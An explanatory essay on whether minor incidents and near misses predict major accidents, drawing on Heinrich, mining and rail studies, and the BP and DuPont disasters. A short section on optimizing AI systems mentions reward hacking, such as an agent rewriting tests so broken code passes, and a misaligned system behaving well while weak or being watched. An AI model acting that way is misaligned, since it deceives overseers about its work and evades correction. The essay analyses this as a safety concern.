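# Incident Pyramids and Near Misses as Warnings When the Hazard Is an Optimizing System

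## What do incident pyramids claim, and what is an optimizing system?

An incident pyramid is a diagram in which a few severe accidents sit above many minor ones, which sit above even more events that hurt nobody. The term also refers to the theory that small and large events share causes, so an organisation can learn about its next disaster from minor injuries and near misses. Safety programmes in industry and transport have relied on some version of this theory since the 1930s. It is most appealing where disasters are rare. Managers of a refinery that explodes once in forty years have almost no explosions to study, but they may have a leak to study every month.

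Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are in a similar position. They have a growing record of small failures and want to know what they can infer from it about large ones. Whether they can use that record as a factory uses its first-aid book depends partly on what the pyramid claims and partly on how an AI system differs from a factory floor.

### Heinrich's figures and Bird's

Herbert William Heinrich was an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company in the United States. In his book *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. The diagram of these numbers became known as Heinrich's triangle.

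Heinrich defined "major injury" more broadly than most people who cite him do. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compared the four editions of Heinrich's book and found nearly the same definitions in each. A major injury was any case reported to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner. A minor injury was a scratch, bruise or cut that needed first aid, and a no-injury accident was an unplanned event, such as a slip or a flying object, that could have hurt someone or damaged property. Most of the cases at the top of the triangle were therefore far from fatal. Manuele mentions a safety director who thought that one death and 30 cases of days away from work had confirmed the ratio, but all 31 were major injuries by Heinrich's definition.

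The origin of the triangle's numbers is unclear. Heinrich used 12,000 closed insurance claims and 63,000 records from plant owners, many of them reports that supervisors had filled in, to support a different claim, that unsafe acts by workers cause 88% of accidents. Popular accounts often attach those 75,000 records to the triangle as well. For the triangle, Heinrich mentions only an "absorbing study" in the first three editions of his book, and gives its size as over 5,000 cases in the fourth, published 28 years after the first. The files no longer exist, and Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition, said that he and his co-author had only the earlier editions to work from. Manuele doubts that the database ever existed, because at 300 no-injury accidents in every 330, a set of 5,000 cases would have to include more than 4,500 in which nobody was hurt, and few companies in the 1920s would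 have opened a file on such an event.

That is only an inference, but Heinrich was less attached to the ratio than his followers were. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011), a safety practitioner's notes on the 1941 edition, cites one page where Heinrich concedes that probably nobody will ever know the exact number of no-injury accidents, and another where he gives a quite different ratio, 1 to 82 to 2,553. It seems fairest to treat 300-29-1 as an illustration.

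Heinrich's 1929 paper for insurance actuaries, *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, separated the cause of an accident, the accident itself and the resulting injury, which accident records tended to blur. For example, a worker engages in an unsafe practice (the cause), collides with a fixed object (the accident) and breaks his arm (the injury). Heinrich thought the details of the injury, including its severity, were of little use for prevention. If he was right, a collision that leaves a bruise is as informative as one that breaks an arm, and there are many more such collisions to study. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* gives the everyday example of a trip hazard left in a workplace. Many people will stumble unhurt, a few will bruise or sprain something, and one may break a limb.

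The pyramid's claim depends on the accidents being of one kind. In the first edition, Heinrich gave all 330 the same cause. In the second he called them "similar" and "of the same kind", and in the third he added that they involved the same person. He never explained the changes, and Manuele criticizes him for this. *Discussing Heinrich* treats "similar" as the key word of the theory, since a reader who keeps it in mind will not expect that reducing slips and trips will prevent refinery explosions. *Heinrich's Local Rationality* (Busch, 2019) also defends Heinrich, against critics whose claims about him don't hold up when his work is read properly. But even among similar accidents, the proportions depend on the hazard. Manuele's example is a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth storey. Heinrich's ratio would give him ten chances in eleven of escaping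 unhurt, which is far too high for such a fall.

Later researchers produced pyramids with different ratios, and no ratio is universal. In the late 1960s Frank Bird analyzed about 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies and found 1 serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage only and 600 near misses. Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, compares Bird's figures with a 1972 study of 50 plants belonging to one multinational, which found 1 major injury for every 19 minor ones and 175 cases of damage or near miss. Ratios vary far more between industries. In British figures that Rebbitt reproduces, oil production had 126 non-injury events for each reportable injury, and construction had 3,569. Some of this variation comes from differences in definitions and in how diligently people report events, and some comes from differences in the work itself.

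### Three claims in one diagram

People who cite the pyramid may mean any of three claims. The first is that the ratio between the layers stays roughly constant. The second, the common-cause assumption, is that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so minor accidents reveal what causes major ones. The third and most practical, proportional removal, is that preventing small events will cut large ones by the same fraction. Bird and George Germain made this claim explicit in a later book. According to Rebbitt, they held that reporting and preventing minor incidents shrinks the whole pyramid.

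Even if the ratio of less serious accidents to major injuries is stable, preventing some of the less serious accidents may not prevent the same proportion of major injuries. Imagine a building site that records ten times Heinrich's totals over ten years, with 3,000 no-injury accidents, 290 minor injuries and 10 major injuries, in the same proportions every year. If the site takes on twice as much work, it doubles its exposure (the number of occasions on which something could go wrong), so the counts double and the ratio holds. Now suppose that two hazards cause these accidents, in the invented split below.

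| | No injury | Minor injury | Major injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips over loose cables | 2,900 | 288 | 2 |
| Falls at floor openings | 100 | 2 | 8 |
| Whole site | 3,000 | 290 | 10 |
| Whole site after trips are halved | 1,550 | 146 | 9 |

The managers run a campaign against loose cables and halve the number of trips. Over the next ten years of the same work, accidents fall by 48% and minor injuries by half, but major injuries only fall from ten to nine. The theory worked well within each row. The same cable causes both the stumble and the broken wrist, so halving the trips also halved the major injuries from tripping. The theory failed for the site as a whole because most major injuries had other causes. The old ratio was accurate for a particular mix of work and hazards, and the campaign changed that mix. If the ratio had stayed the same, major injuries would have fallen in proportion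 to accidents, but records from before the campaign cannot show that the ratio will stay the same.

The mismatch can be much worse with a major hazard, meaning one that could kill many people or do comparable damage in a single event. A tank of flammable gas may cause no recorded injuries for decades. Accident statistics are needed to tell how closely real industries resemble the imaginary site. Paul Difford, a British writer on accident causation whom Rebbitt cites, rejects proportional removal and doubts that all incidents share causes, but he thinks Heinrich was right to tell investigators to look for common causes. On his view, investigators would have to establish a shared cause case by case, whatever the statistics show.

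### What a near-miss programme does

A near miss is an event that did no harm but could have done so under slightly different circumstances, such as a hammer landing beside a worker. Safety engineers also use the term "precursor event" for an event that completes part of a path to a disaster, whether or not it does harm itself. A backup pump that fails during a routine check is a precursor, even if nobody is in danger at the time.

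The best-known programme for collecting such events is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential, voluntary reports from pilots, flight attendants and controllers. The United States set it up in 1976 in response to the crash of TWA Flight 514, which flew into high ground in December 1974 on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous response from air traffic control. Another airline had earlier had a similar near miss but had warned only its own pilots.

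A pilot who misreads an instruction but notices in time typically files a report with NASA rather than the aviation regulator, because people are reluctant to confess to an office that can take away their licence. Analysts classify the report by type and urgency, investigate where necessary by calling the reporter and looking for similar earlier reports, and then remove identifying details. The system has no power to order a correction, so it alerts the regulator, airport or manufacturer that can make one. Finally, it shares what it has learned through a public database and a newsletter, so that crews at other airlines can learn from the incident. In a factory, a single safety department may carry out all five steps.

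All of this requires only that the near miss and some future accident share a cause that somebody can find, not that there be a fixed ratio. The number of reports is not a good measure of danger, because it rises when staff come to trust the reporting system as well as when conditions get worse.

Research on high-reliability organisations gives another reason to pay attention to small failures. From the 1980s a group of American researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which run dangerous operations with remarkably few accidents. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe called one of the habits of such organisations "preoccupation with failure". Staff treat a small lapse as a possible sign of trouble in the whole system, and they distrust long runs of success because people tend to relax during them. The argument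 rests on how disasters happen in complex plants. The psychologist James Reason, whom Manuele quotes, describes latent conditions, such as poor design or gaps in supervision, which can lie dormant for years until they combine with local circumstances and somebody's error. Investigating a small failure can reveal one of these conditions before that happens.

Pyramid theorists and high-reliability theorists disagree about much, but both assume that the hazard stays the same. A weak valve that leaked on Tuesday, for example, will still be weak next month unless someone replaces it.

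### Systems that search

An optimizing system searches for the actions that score best on some objective. A satellite navigation device, for example, compares routes and picks the fastest. Suppose it sends a stream of cars down a narrow lane, the residents complain, and the council closes the lane. The device will now pick the next-fastest route, which may pass a school. The council has dealt with the failure it saw, but the objective still gives no weight to quiet streets or to children. Taping down a loose cable does not shift the danger elsewhere in this way. An adaptive hazard is a source of harm whose behaviour changes in response to detection, correction or defences, and the rerouted traffic is a mild example.

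In AI, "optimization" can refer to two different searches. One takes place in training. A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The training process runs the model on examples or tasks, scores the results and shifts the numbers slightly so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. The training process does the searching and the model is the result, so the model need not have any aim of its own for this to work.

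The finished model may carry out the other search while it works. Developers increasingly run models as agents, which use software tools over many steps to complete a task. An agent repairing a program will run the tests, read the error message, change some code and run the tests again. If one approach fails, it tries another. The numbers inside the model usually stay fixed throughout. It is an open question how far such a model pursues a consistent objective rather than reproducing habits from its training, and the answer may differ between models and tasks.

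Developers look for failures during both evaluation and deployment. Evaluation is testing under conditions the tester controls, usually before release. Deployment is the use of the model for real work, by customers or inside the company. A model may behave differently in the two settings, especially if it has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes it is probably being tested. Misalignment is an AI system's disposition to act against what its developers or users intend. Reward hacking is getting a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes.

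That last example also shows why it helps to speak of visible failures, those that the people responsible for a system detect and recognise as failures. A broken arm is hard to overlook, but a rewritten test produces the same green tick as a working program, so it is recorded as a success unless someone reads the code.

Small failures may not give reliable warning when the system that produces them is being optimized, or is itself optimizing. For the building site, the main worry was that common and severe accidents might have separate causes. With an AI system, the warning could fail even if the causes were shared. Developers who train against a visible failure may remove the disposition behind it, or they may leave the disposition in place and remove only the signs they knew how to look for. A misaligned system might also behave well while it is weak, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued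 in 2014. The count of small failures would fall in any of these cases, so nobody could tell from the count alone whether the danger had fallen too.

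## Do minor incidents predict major ones in industry and transport?

Minor incidents predict deaths to some extent, but the link is weaker than the pyramid suggests, and part of it arises because large workplaces have more accidents of every kind. The link is most reliable when researchers compare events that involve the same hazard, and it often disappears when they add up all of an organisation's injuries.

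Researchers have tested the pyramid on mines, railways, factories, building sites and airlines. Their results seem to conflict, but they were often testing different claims. Some compared the numbers of small and large accidents, which bears on the constant ratio, while others compared causes, which bears on the common-cause assumption. Proportional removal is the hardest claim to test, because researchers would have to reduce minor incidents at some workplaces and not at others, then compare how many people later died at each.

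A pyramid in accident statistics is weak evidence that minor and severe accidents share causes. Jörgensen (2015) observes that European Union statistics have roughly this shape, with many more minor accidents than fatal or disabling ones, and asks whether Heinrich's idea is useful for the many accidents in the Eurostat database. The statistics would have the same shape even if minor and severe accidents had nothing in common, as long as severe ones were rarer. Even a constant ratio need not mean shared causes, since an organisation that doubles its work can expect about twice as many accidents of every kind.

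### Deaths in American mines

The largest test of whether small accidents predict deaths comes from mining. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used reports that US mines must file with the federal mine-safety regulator, covering 27,446 mines between 2000 and 2012. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death during a year, or roughly one case for every 300 years of mine operation.

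Yorio and Moore looked at whether the number of incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For rare events, the odds are nearly the same as the chance itself. An odds ratio of 1.10 means that the odds of a death the following year are 10% higher with each additional incident. A ratio of 1 means no association.

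The researchers first considered each type of incident separately, then put all four types into one model along with the number of hours worked at the mine.

| Type of incident | Number recorded | Odds ratio, considered alone | Odds ratio, adjusted for hours and other incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
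| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every type of incident predicted deaths when considered alone. Disabling injuries had the strongest association and events without injury the weakest, as the pyramid would suggest. Contrary to the pyramid's order, injuries without lost workdays predicted deaths better than injuries with them. After the adjustment, neither of these two types was clearly associated with deaths.

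Mines that went on to have a death had averaged 5.48 lost-time injuries in the previous year, about ten times the average of 0.53 at other mines. Per 200,000 hours worked, the figures were 3.62 and 1.70, only about a twofold difference. Mine size probably accounts for much of the change, because a mine that employs 1,000 people will usually have more injuries than one that employs ten, and it also has more people who could die. These raw counts therefore greatly overstate the link between injuries and later deaths.

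The odds ratios also don't support a fixed ratio between layers. When each type of event was considered alone, about 25 events without injury raised the odds of a death as much as one disabling injury did, because 1.08 to the 25th power is a little over 6.6. With the adjusted figures, it takes about 16. Yorio and Moore rejected a fixed ratio and cited a study of medication errors in healthcare that also found no evidence of one.

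Even a real association may not help much in forecasting deaths at a single mine. If a mine has a 0.3% chance of a death next year, one more disabling injury would raise that to about 2% on the unadjusted figure and about 0.4% on the adjusted one. Its managers would still be right to investigate the injury, but they could not infer from it that a death was coming. A regulator with thousands of mines to inspect could make better use of such small differences.

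Although the events without injury had a small odds ratio, they were almost seven times as common per hour worked at mines that later had a death as at other mines, a much larger gap than for lost-time injuries. Mines had to report these events because they were on a list of dangerous events, which includes unplanned explosions, failures of hoisting equipment and fires that burn for more than half an hour. About 75% of them were unplanned falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, and many of these could have killed a miner if he had been standing in a different place. They were very different from the slips and flying objects at the bottom of Heinrich's triangle. Yorio and Moore speculate that these events shared more of their causes with fatal accidents than ordinary injuries did.

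Another possible explanation is that roof falls predicted deaths partly because they happen in underground mines, where the work is more dangerous anyway. Nearly half the mines in the data were sand and gravel operations, which typically dig in the open and have no roof to fall, and the adjusted model had no term for the type of mine. Separating the two explanations would require comparing underground mines that had many roof falls with similar underground mines that had few.

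Yorio and Moore also sorted injuries by the number of working days lost. After adjusting for hours worked, they found that mines with more than 100 lost or restricted days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year as mines with none. Mines with 16 days or fewer had no higher odds than mines with none. This fits the pyramid better, but they had tried several groupings and kept those that showed clear differences. Groupings chosen that way tend to look more convincing than they would in new data.

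Their study therefore supports a loose version of the first claim, in which more small incidents go with a higher chance of death but at no fixed ratio. It did not test whether the incidents shared causes. Yorio and Moore nevertheless concluded that if mines reduced minor incidents, "a decline of an unknown proportion should be expected" in severe ones. An association can't establish what would happen if managers intervened. If poor maintenance causes both cut hands and roof falls, better maintenance will reduce both, but thicker gloves will reduce only the cuts.

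### How much of an injury rate is luck

Most companies track the total recordable incident rate rather than roof falls. This rate is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. In the United States, an injury is recordable if, for example, it requires medical treatment beyond first aid. According to a 2021 journal article by Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, companies have used this rate as their primary measure of safety for nearly 50 years.

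In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020), Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues analyzed 17 years of data covering more than a trillion hours of work. They found no discernible association between the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) and deaths. They also concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random, and that using the rate to compare companies, projects or teams is invalid in nearly every practical circumstance.

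The number of injuries in a given year can be mostly random even when each injury has a clear cause. Suppose that a firm with 100 employees has an underlying rate of one recordable injury a year, and that injuries occur independently. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, the firm has a 37% chance of recording no injuries this year, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. A manager could easily see the count fall from two to zero and credit a new training course when the underlying rate had not changed.

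A larger workforce helps, but the recorded rate still varies widely by chance. A firm with 1,000 employees and the same underlying rate would average ten injuries a year. In about 96% of years it would record between 4 and 16, so its published rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6. Companies often report the rate to two decimal places, which makes it look far more precise than it is.

This result conflicts less with the mining study than it seems to. A recordable rate is already adjusted for hours worked, and most of the injuries in it are neither fatal nor permanently disabling. These are roughly the injuries that were no longer associated with deaths once Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours and for other incidents. Disabling injuries and dangerous events in which nobody was hurt were still associated with deaths, but disabling injuries are too rare to affect a recordable rate much, and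 the rate excludes events without injury.

So Hallowell and colleagues' finding is strong evidence against using the recordable rate to gauge fatal risk. It is much weaker evidence against learning from small events, because an injury rate contains no information about causes. Two companies can have the same rate even if ten employees at one strained their backs and ten at the other needed stitches after catching a hand in an unguarded machine.

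### Do small and large accidents have the same causes?

To test the common-cause assumption, researchers typically sort the causes that investigators found into categories such as equipment failure, poor communication or lack of training. They then compare how often each category appears among near misses and among accidents. If the assumption is right, the proportions should be similar.

The most favourable results come from railways. *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) compared the causes of accidents and near misses at one British railway company. According to Yorio and Moore, a 2004 paper by the same researchers, also on British railways, found consistent causes for events of low and high severity. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) reported a similar test on Dutch railways.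 A SPAD, or "signal passed at danger", occurs when a train passes a red signal without permission. The Dutch study found the same pattern of causes in the accidents as in the near misses.

A signal passed at danger is almost an ideal case for the pyramid. A driver who runs a red signal and stops short of another train has made the same error as a driver who hits it. The only difference may be the distance to the other train, which has little to do with why the driver missed the signal. If Heinrich was right that the severity of the outcome is largely luck, we would expect to see it here.

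Even so, broad categories make similar patterns easier to find. "Poor communication" could cover both a muttered instruction on a platform and a signalling centre that never passed on a warning, which would need different remedies. With only a few accidents, even quite different causes could also produce patterns that no statistical test would distinguish.

Studies that cover many hazards at once have given less support to the idea that minor incidents predict major ones. In *Causation of Severe and Fatal Accidents in the Manufacturing Sector*, Carrillo-Castrillo, Rubio-Romero and Onieva analyzed official investigation reports from Andalusia in southern Spain. They found that slight accidents had different causes from more serious ones, and that causes also differed with the mechanism of the accident, meaning how the person was harmed.

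The second finding could explain the first. If tripping causes most slight accidents in a factory and unguarded machines cause most severe ones, the common-cause assumption will fail for the factory as a whole, as it did on the imaginary building site. It may still hold within tripping accidents and within machine accidents.

Construction provides some evidence that the mix changes in this way. Winge and Albrechtsen (2018) compared samples of construction injuries in Norway and found that the distribution of accident types varied with severity. They attributed this to differences in the work, the type of hazard, and the type and amount of energy involved. A person who falls from a roof hits the ground with much more energy than a person who trips on a kerb, so falls from roofs make up a larger share of deaths than of minor injuries.

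Critics of the pyramid also cite a 1998 study by Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen of fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finnish construction. Yorio and Moore list it among the studies that found distinct causes for accidents of different severity. The study is evidence against treating a building industry's accidents as one population, but weaker evidence against the narrower assumption that falls that break an ankle and falls that kill have the same causes.

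Matching single causes may also be too simple a test. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) treats that hypothesis as a claim about networks of factors. On this view, a near miss and a crash could each involve a tired pilot, but the more useful similarity might be how the airline's rosters, its commercial pressures and the regulator's rules combined to put a tired pilot in the cockpit.

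### What happens when hazards are mixed

The Netherlands has unusually detailed accident records, which make it possible to study hazards separately. *Investigated Serious Occupational Accidents in The Netherlands, 1998–2009* (Bellamy, Manuel and Oh, 2014) analyzes 23,030 accidents that the Dutch Labour Inspectorate investigated. All led to death, permanent injury or a hospital admission. The database sorts them into 36 types of hazard, such as falling from a ladder or touching the moving parts of a machine.

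Each hazard has its own "bow-tie", a diagram with the release of the hazard in the middle. The barriers that should prevent the release, such as a machine guard, are on the left, and those that should limit the harm, such as an emergency stop, are on the right. For each accident, analysts used the inspectors' reports to record which barriers had failed and why. They can therefore see which hazards improved, whereas a national total would show only that there had been some improvement.

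The annual number of victims fell by about 49 a year from 1998 to 2009, when it averaged 1,979. But only 9 of the 36 hazards had a statistically significant decrease, and those nine account for 47 of the 49. Contact with moving machine parts accounts for 21. Falls from scaffolds became less common, but falls from ladders did not change significantly, and more people were trapped between or against objects.

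Deaths also fell, by about three a year from an average of 76. According to the trend lines fitted by Bellamy and colleagues, deaths fell by about 36% over the period and the total number of victims by about 24%. The ratio of deaths to all victims therefore changed, even within this group of serious accidents.

The study can't show whether the rest of the pyramid behaved in the same way, because it covers only about 1% of the country's occupational accidents. Bellamy and colleagues say the connection between this 1% and the other 99% is unknown. They postulate that minor and serious accidents from the same hazard have the same types of causes, but they expect the mix of hazards to differ, because some hazards tend to do more serious harm. Falls on level ground and muscle strain are more typical of the minor accidents. In a separate 2015 paper, Bellamy argued that smaller accidents can help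 people prevent major ones, provided the comparison stays within one type of hazard.

When pooled figures combine hazards with very different ratios of minor injuries to deaths, the two totals can move in opposite directions. Suppose dockers in a country's ports move some goods by hand and others with forklift trucks. Over five years, lifting and carrying cause one death for every 2,000 minor injuries, and forklifts cause one for every 10. The ports then replace much of the lifting with forklifts. Over the next five years, total minor injuries could fall while deaths rise, even though both ratios stay the same.

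| | Minor injuries before | Deaths before | Minor injuries after | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting and carrying | 4,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Forklift trucks | 40 | 4 | 80 | 8 |
| All ports | 4,040 | 6 | 2,080 | 9 |

Overall, minor injuries fall by 49% and deaths rise by 50%. A port authority that tracked only the minor-injury total would think its docks had become about twice as safe. Tracking forklifts separately would have given an accurate warning, since minor injuries and deaths from forklifts both doubled.

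A wide range of numbers gives this result. Forklift work has 200 times as many deaths per minor injury as lifting does. If lifting injuries fall by 2,000, there is one fewer death, but 10 additional forklift injuries are enough to offset that. So if forklift injuries rise by more than 10 but fewer than 2,000, total deaths rise while total minor injuries fall.

The same thing can happen when researchers compare companies. A port that still relies on manual labour will have more injuries and fewer deaths than a mechanized one. Across an industry, this could produce a negative correlation between injuries and deaths even if every hazard followed the pyramid perfectly. So when a study of pooled accidents finds no correlation, or a negative one, the common-cause assumption may still be true of each hazard.

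If analysts could explain every unfavourable result this way, dividing accidents into narrower groups until the causes match, no evidence could count against the assumption. The Dutch database partly avoids this problem because its hazard types are defined by how the harm occurs, such as a fall from a scaffold, so an analyst can classify an accident without knowing how badly the victim was hurt.

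### Too few deaths to count

Separating the hazards solves one problem but worsens another, because it divides an already small number of deaths. The 909 deaths in the Dutch data average about 25 for each type of hazard over 12 years, or two a year. With counts that small, a real change is hard to tell from chance. Yorio and Moore had a similar difficulty when they tried to relate incidents to deaths month by month. So many months had no incidents and no deaths that every association vanished, so they used whole years instead.

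Critics of the pyramid often cite airlines as another industry in which incident rates fail to track the risk of death, but fatal airline crashes are extremely rare. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, Barnett and Wang (2000) calculated that a passenger who took a random domestic jet flight in the United States every day would go about 19,000 years before dying in a crash, a risk of about one in seven million per flight. At that rate, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have the equivalent of one crash with no survivors every 19 years.

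Over five or ten years, many airlines would therefore have no passenger deaths, and a single crash could move an airline from the safest group to the most dangerous. Even if incidents contain useful information about risk, a comparison between airlines could easily fail to reveal it. For the same reason, an airline with no crashes in ten years may be no safer than one that had a crash.

Proportional removal is also hard to test because deaths are rare. Suppose regulators wanted to know whether a programme against minor injuries cut fatal years at mines by a fifth, and they randomly assigned half the mines to it. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect, they would need about 350 fatal years in the half without the programme. At one fatal year in 300, each half would need about 105,000 years of mine operation. Together, the two halves would need roughly as much data as the entire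 13-year record that Yorio and Moore used. Few industries could run such an experiment, and it would need to be about four times as large if the programme cut fatal years by a tenth.

### Uneven reporting and different comparisons

Deaths are hard to hide, but minor injuries may go unrecorded. Suppose two building sites each have 100 minor injuries a year and the same risk of a death. Workers at one site trust their managers and report 90 of the injuries, while workers at the other report 30. The first site then looks three times as dangerous in the records. If its managers also use the reports to fix problems, it may become the safer site, and sites with more recorded injuries will then have fewer deaths. Financial incentives can widen the gap in reporting, for example when a supervisor's bonus depends on a low injury count.

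The mining data may have shown an association for events without injury partly because those events are reported more consistently than near misses. Federal rules specify which events a mine must report, and a collapsed roof is harder to overlook than a near miss that only one worker saw. Yorio and Moore still list underreporting as a limitation of their data, and voluntary near-miss schemes are more prone to it.

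Researchers also get different answers depending on whether they compare workplaces with each other or follow one workplace over time. For example, if one mine has about ten injuries a year and a 2% annual chance of a death, and another has about one injury and a 0.2% chance, an inspector would be right to visit the first more often. But if the first mine's injuries dropped from twelve one year to eight the next, that might be ordinary fluctuation, with the chance of a death still at 2%.

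Yorio and Moore followed the same mines over many years, but their model combines differences between mines with changes inside each one, and its odds ratios can't show how much each contributed. Safety managers usually want to know about the changes, because they watch monthly counts to learn whether their own workplace is becoming more or less dangerous.

National trends have a different weakness, because two series that both decline for 12 years will be strongly correlated even if they are unrelated. Dutch deaths and serious injuries fell together. Bellamy and colleagues checked that a smaller workforce did not explain the decrease, but they could not easily tie it to any particular regulation or programme.

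### One death and many

These studies deal almost entirely with accidents that hurt or killed one person. Of the 23,030 Dutch accidents, about 22,500 had a single victim. Around 500 had more than one; 380 of those had only two, and the largest had 17. The inspectorate's figures also leave out several areas where disasters are a central concern, including aviation, offshore work and nuclear accidents.

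Yorio and Moore recorded only whether a mine had any deaths in a year, partly so that a single catastrophe would not distort the results. This made sense because they wanted to know which mines were likely to have a fatal accident, but it meant that an explosion that killed 20 miners counted the same as a truck accident that killed one.

The "major" accidents in most of this evidence are therefore major in Heinrich's sense or somewhat worse. A fatal fall may well have the same causes as a broken leg, but that gives little reason to expect broken legs to help predict an explosion, which involves different equipment, different safety barriers and often different staff.

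## Why can minor injuries fall while the risk of disaster stays?

Minor injuries can fall while the risk of disaster stays the same because most measures against minor injuries do nothing about explosions, toxic releases and other major hazards. Critics in safety science also argue that injury targets lead people to report fewer injuries, and that most safety spending goes toward preventing frequent accidents. They add that in the safest industries, the few remaining accidents may not resemble anything in the incident reports.

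Workplace injuries in the United States have fallen faster than workplace deaths. Bell (2016) reports in *Innovation in serious injury and fatality (SIF) prevention* that private companies' injury rates fell 62% between 1994 and 2014, while workplace deaths fell 34%. If both figures are rates, there were about 1.7 times as many deaths per recorded injury in 2014 as in 1994. The size of the gap depends on the years chosen. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *25 years of worker injury, illness, and fatality case data*, which covers 1992 to 2016, deaths peaked in 1994 and fell by only 17% from the first year to the last, from 6,217 to 5,190.

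Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Manuele compared American workers' compensation claims in 1999 and 2003. Claims under $2,000 had fallen about three times as much as claims of $10,000 to $50,000, and about five times as much as claims above $50,000. Cost is an imperfect measure of severity. Even after an adjustment for inflation, the same broken leg can move into a higher band if medical prices rise faster than other prices.

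EHS Today's *ASSE* (2005) reports a less convincing figure from a talk by Manuele. Between 1995 and 2001, the share of injuries that kept people off work for 31 days or more rose by nearly 23%. But that share can rise because lesser injuries have become rarer, even if serious injuries have not increased.

### Texas City and La Porte

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, workers were restarting a unit that processes hydrocarbons when a drum overfilled and liquid shot out of the stack.

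The refinery's injury record was excellent. According to Loud (2016), a safety consultant, its rate of reportable incidents was the lowest in its history and a third of the industry's. The company had given the refinery safety awards, and bonuses had risen as a result. Many of the people who died had just returned from a lunch to celebrate the safety record.

Oil and chemical companies distinguish personal safety, which covers accidents such as slips and falls, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials under control inside pipes and vessels. After the explosion, the Board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said that BP had measured its safety by the number of injuries to individuals (*CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, Oil & Gas Journal). Handrails and driving rules can reduce those injuries, but they can't stop a drum from overfilling.

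A separate inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), looked at safety management at all five of BP's American refineries. The Baker Panel, as it is usually called after its chair, James Baker, found that personal safety had improved significantly. But it concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance" (quoted by the journalist Uchenna Izundu).

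BP had better evidence than injury rates but used it poorly. The consultants who inspected the refineries for the panel alleged that staff had ignored thinning pipes and were late with tests of process equipment. They also said the company had failed to learn from near misses at all five sites, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*. Unlike slips and falls, thinning pipes can lead to a release of flammable material.

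Something similar happened at the chemical company DuPont, which was famous for its low injury rates. In 2013 the National Safety Council, a US non-profit, gave DuPont its top safety award. In November 2014, exposure to a toxic chemical killed four employees at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. Loud quotes David Michaels, then head of the federal workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, blaming the deaths on "a failed safety program". OSHA later put DuPont on its list of severe violators.

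Loud also discusses the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, where an explosion killed 11 people in 2010 after seven years without a lost-time injury. Executives were on board that day to congratulate the crew on its safety record.

These cases show that a site can have an exceptionally low injury rate for years while serious hazards go uncorrected, and that managers can mistake the low rate for evidence that those hazards are under control. They can't show that a low rate makes a disaster more likely, or even that it gives no reassurance, because Loud started with three disasters and looked back at the injury records. He left out companies that had equally low rates, and executives who were as proud of them, but never had a disaster.

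### Three critics of the pyramid

Andrew Hale, a safety scientist, argued in 2002 that small and large accidents can share causes when they belong to the same scenario, meaning the same route from a hazard to an injury. *Beyond the Safety Triangle* repeats his example of an object that falls from a crane and may kill, graze or miss a person below. The fall has the same cause in all three cases, so a near miss is as good a warning as a death. People find examples like this so persuasive that they extend the conclusion to accidents that don't share a scenario.

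Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, wrote books about both BP disasters, and Loud relies heavily on them. At Texas City, Hopkins found "a culture of blindness to major risk". His criticism goes further than Hale's because he argues that injury rates can mislead managers about explosions, not just fail to inform them. A manager who believes in the pyramid will take a low injury rate as a sign that the risk of an explosion is also low, and so has less reason to check the equipment.

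Manuele explains how a fatal hazard can grow without causing minor injuries. In one of his examples, a plant produces a colourless, odourless toxic gas in an enclosed area. The detection and alarm system is old and often leaks gas, but managers decide not to replace it and cut the maintenance staff by a third. Employees are supposed to test the air before they enter, but supervisors let them skip the test. Eventually the detector and the alarm both fail, and an employee enters the area and dies.

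None of this had to cause even a first-aid case, so the plant's injury record could have been perfect until the day of the death. But the maintenance log would have shown problems, because the staff could not keep up with the calls to repair the system.

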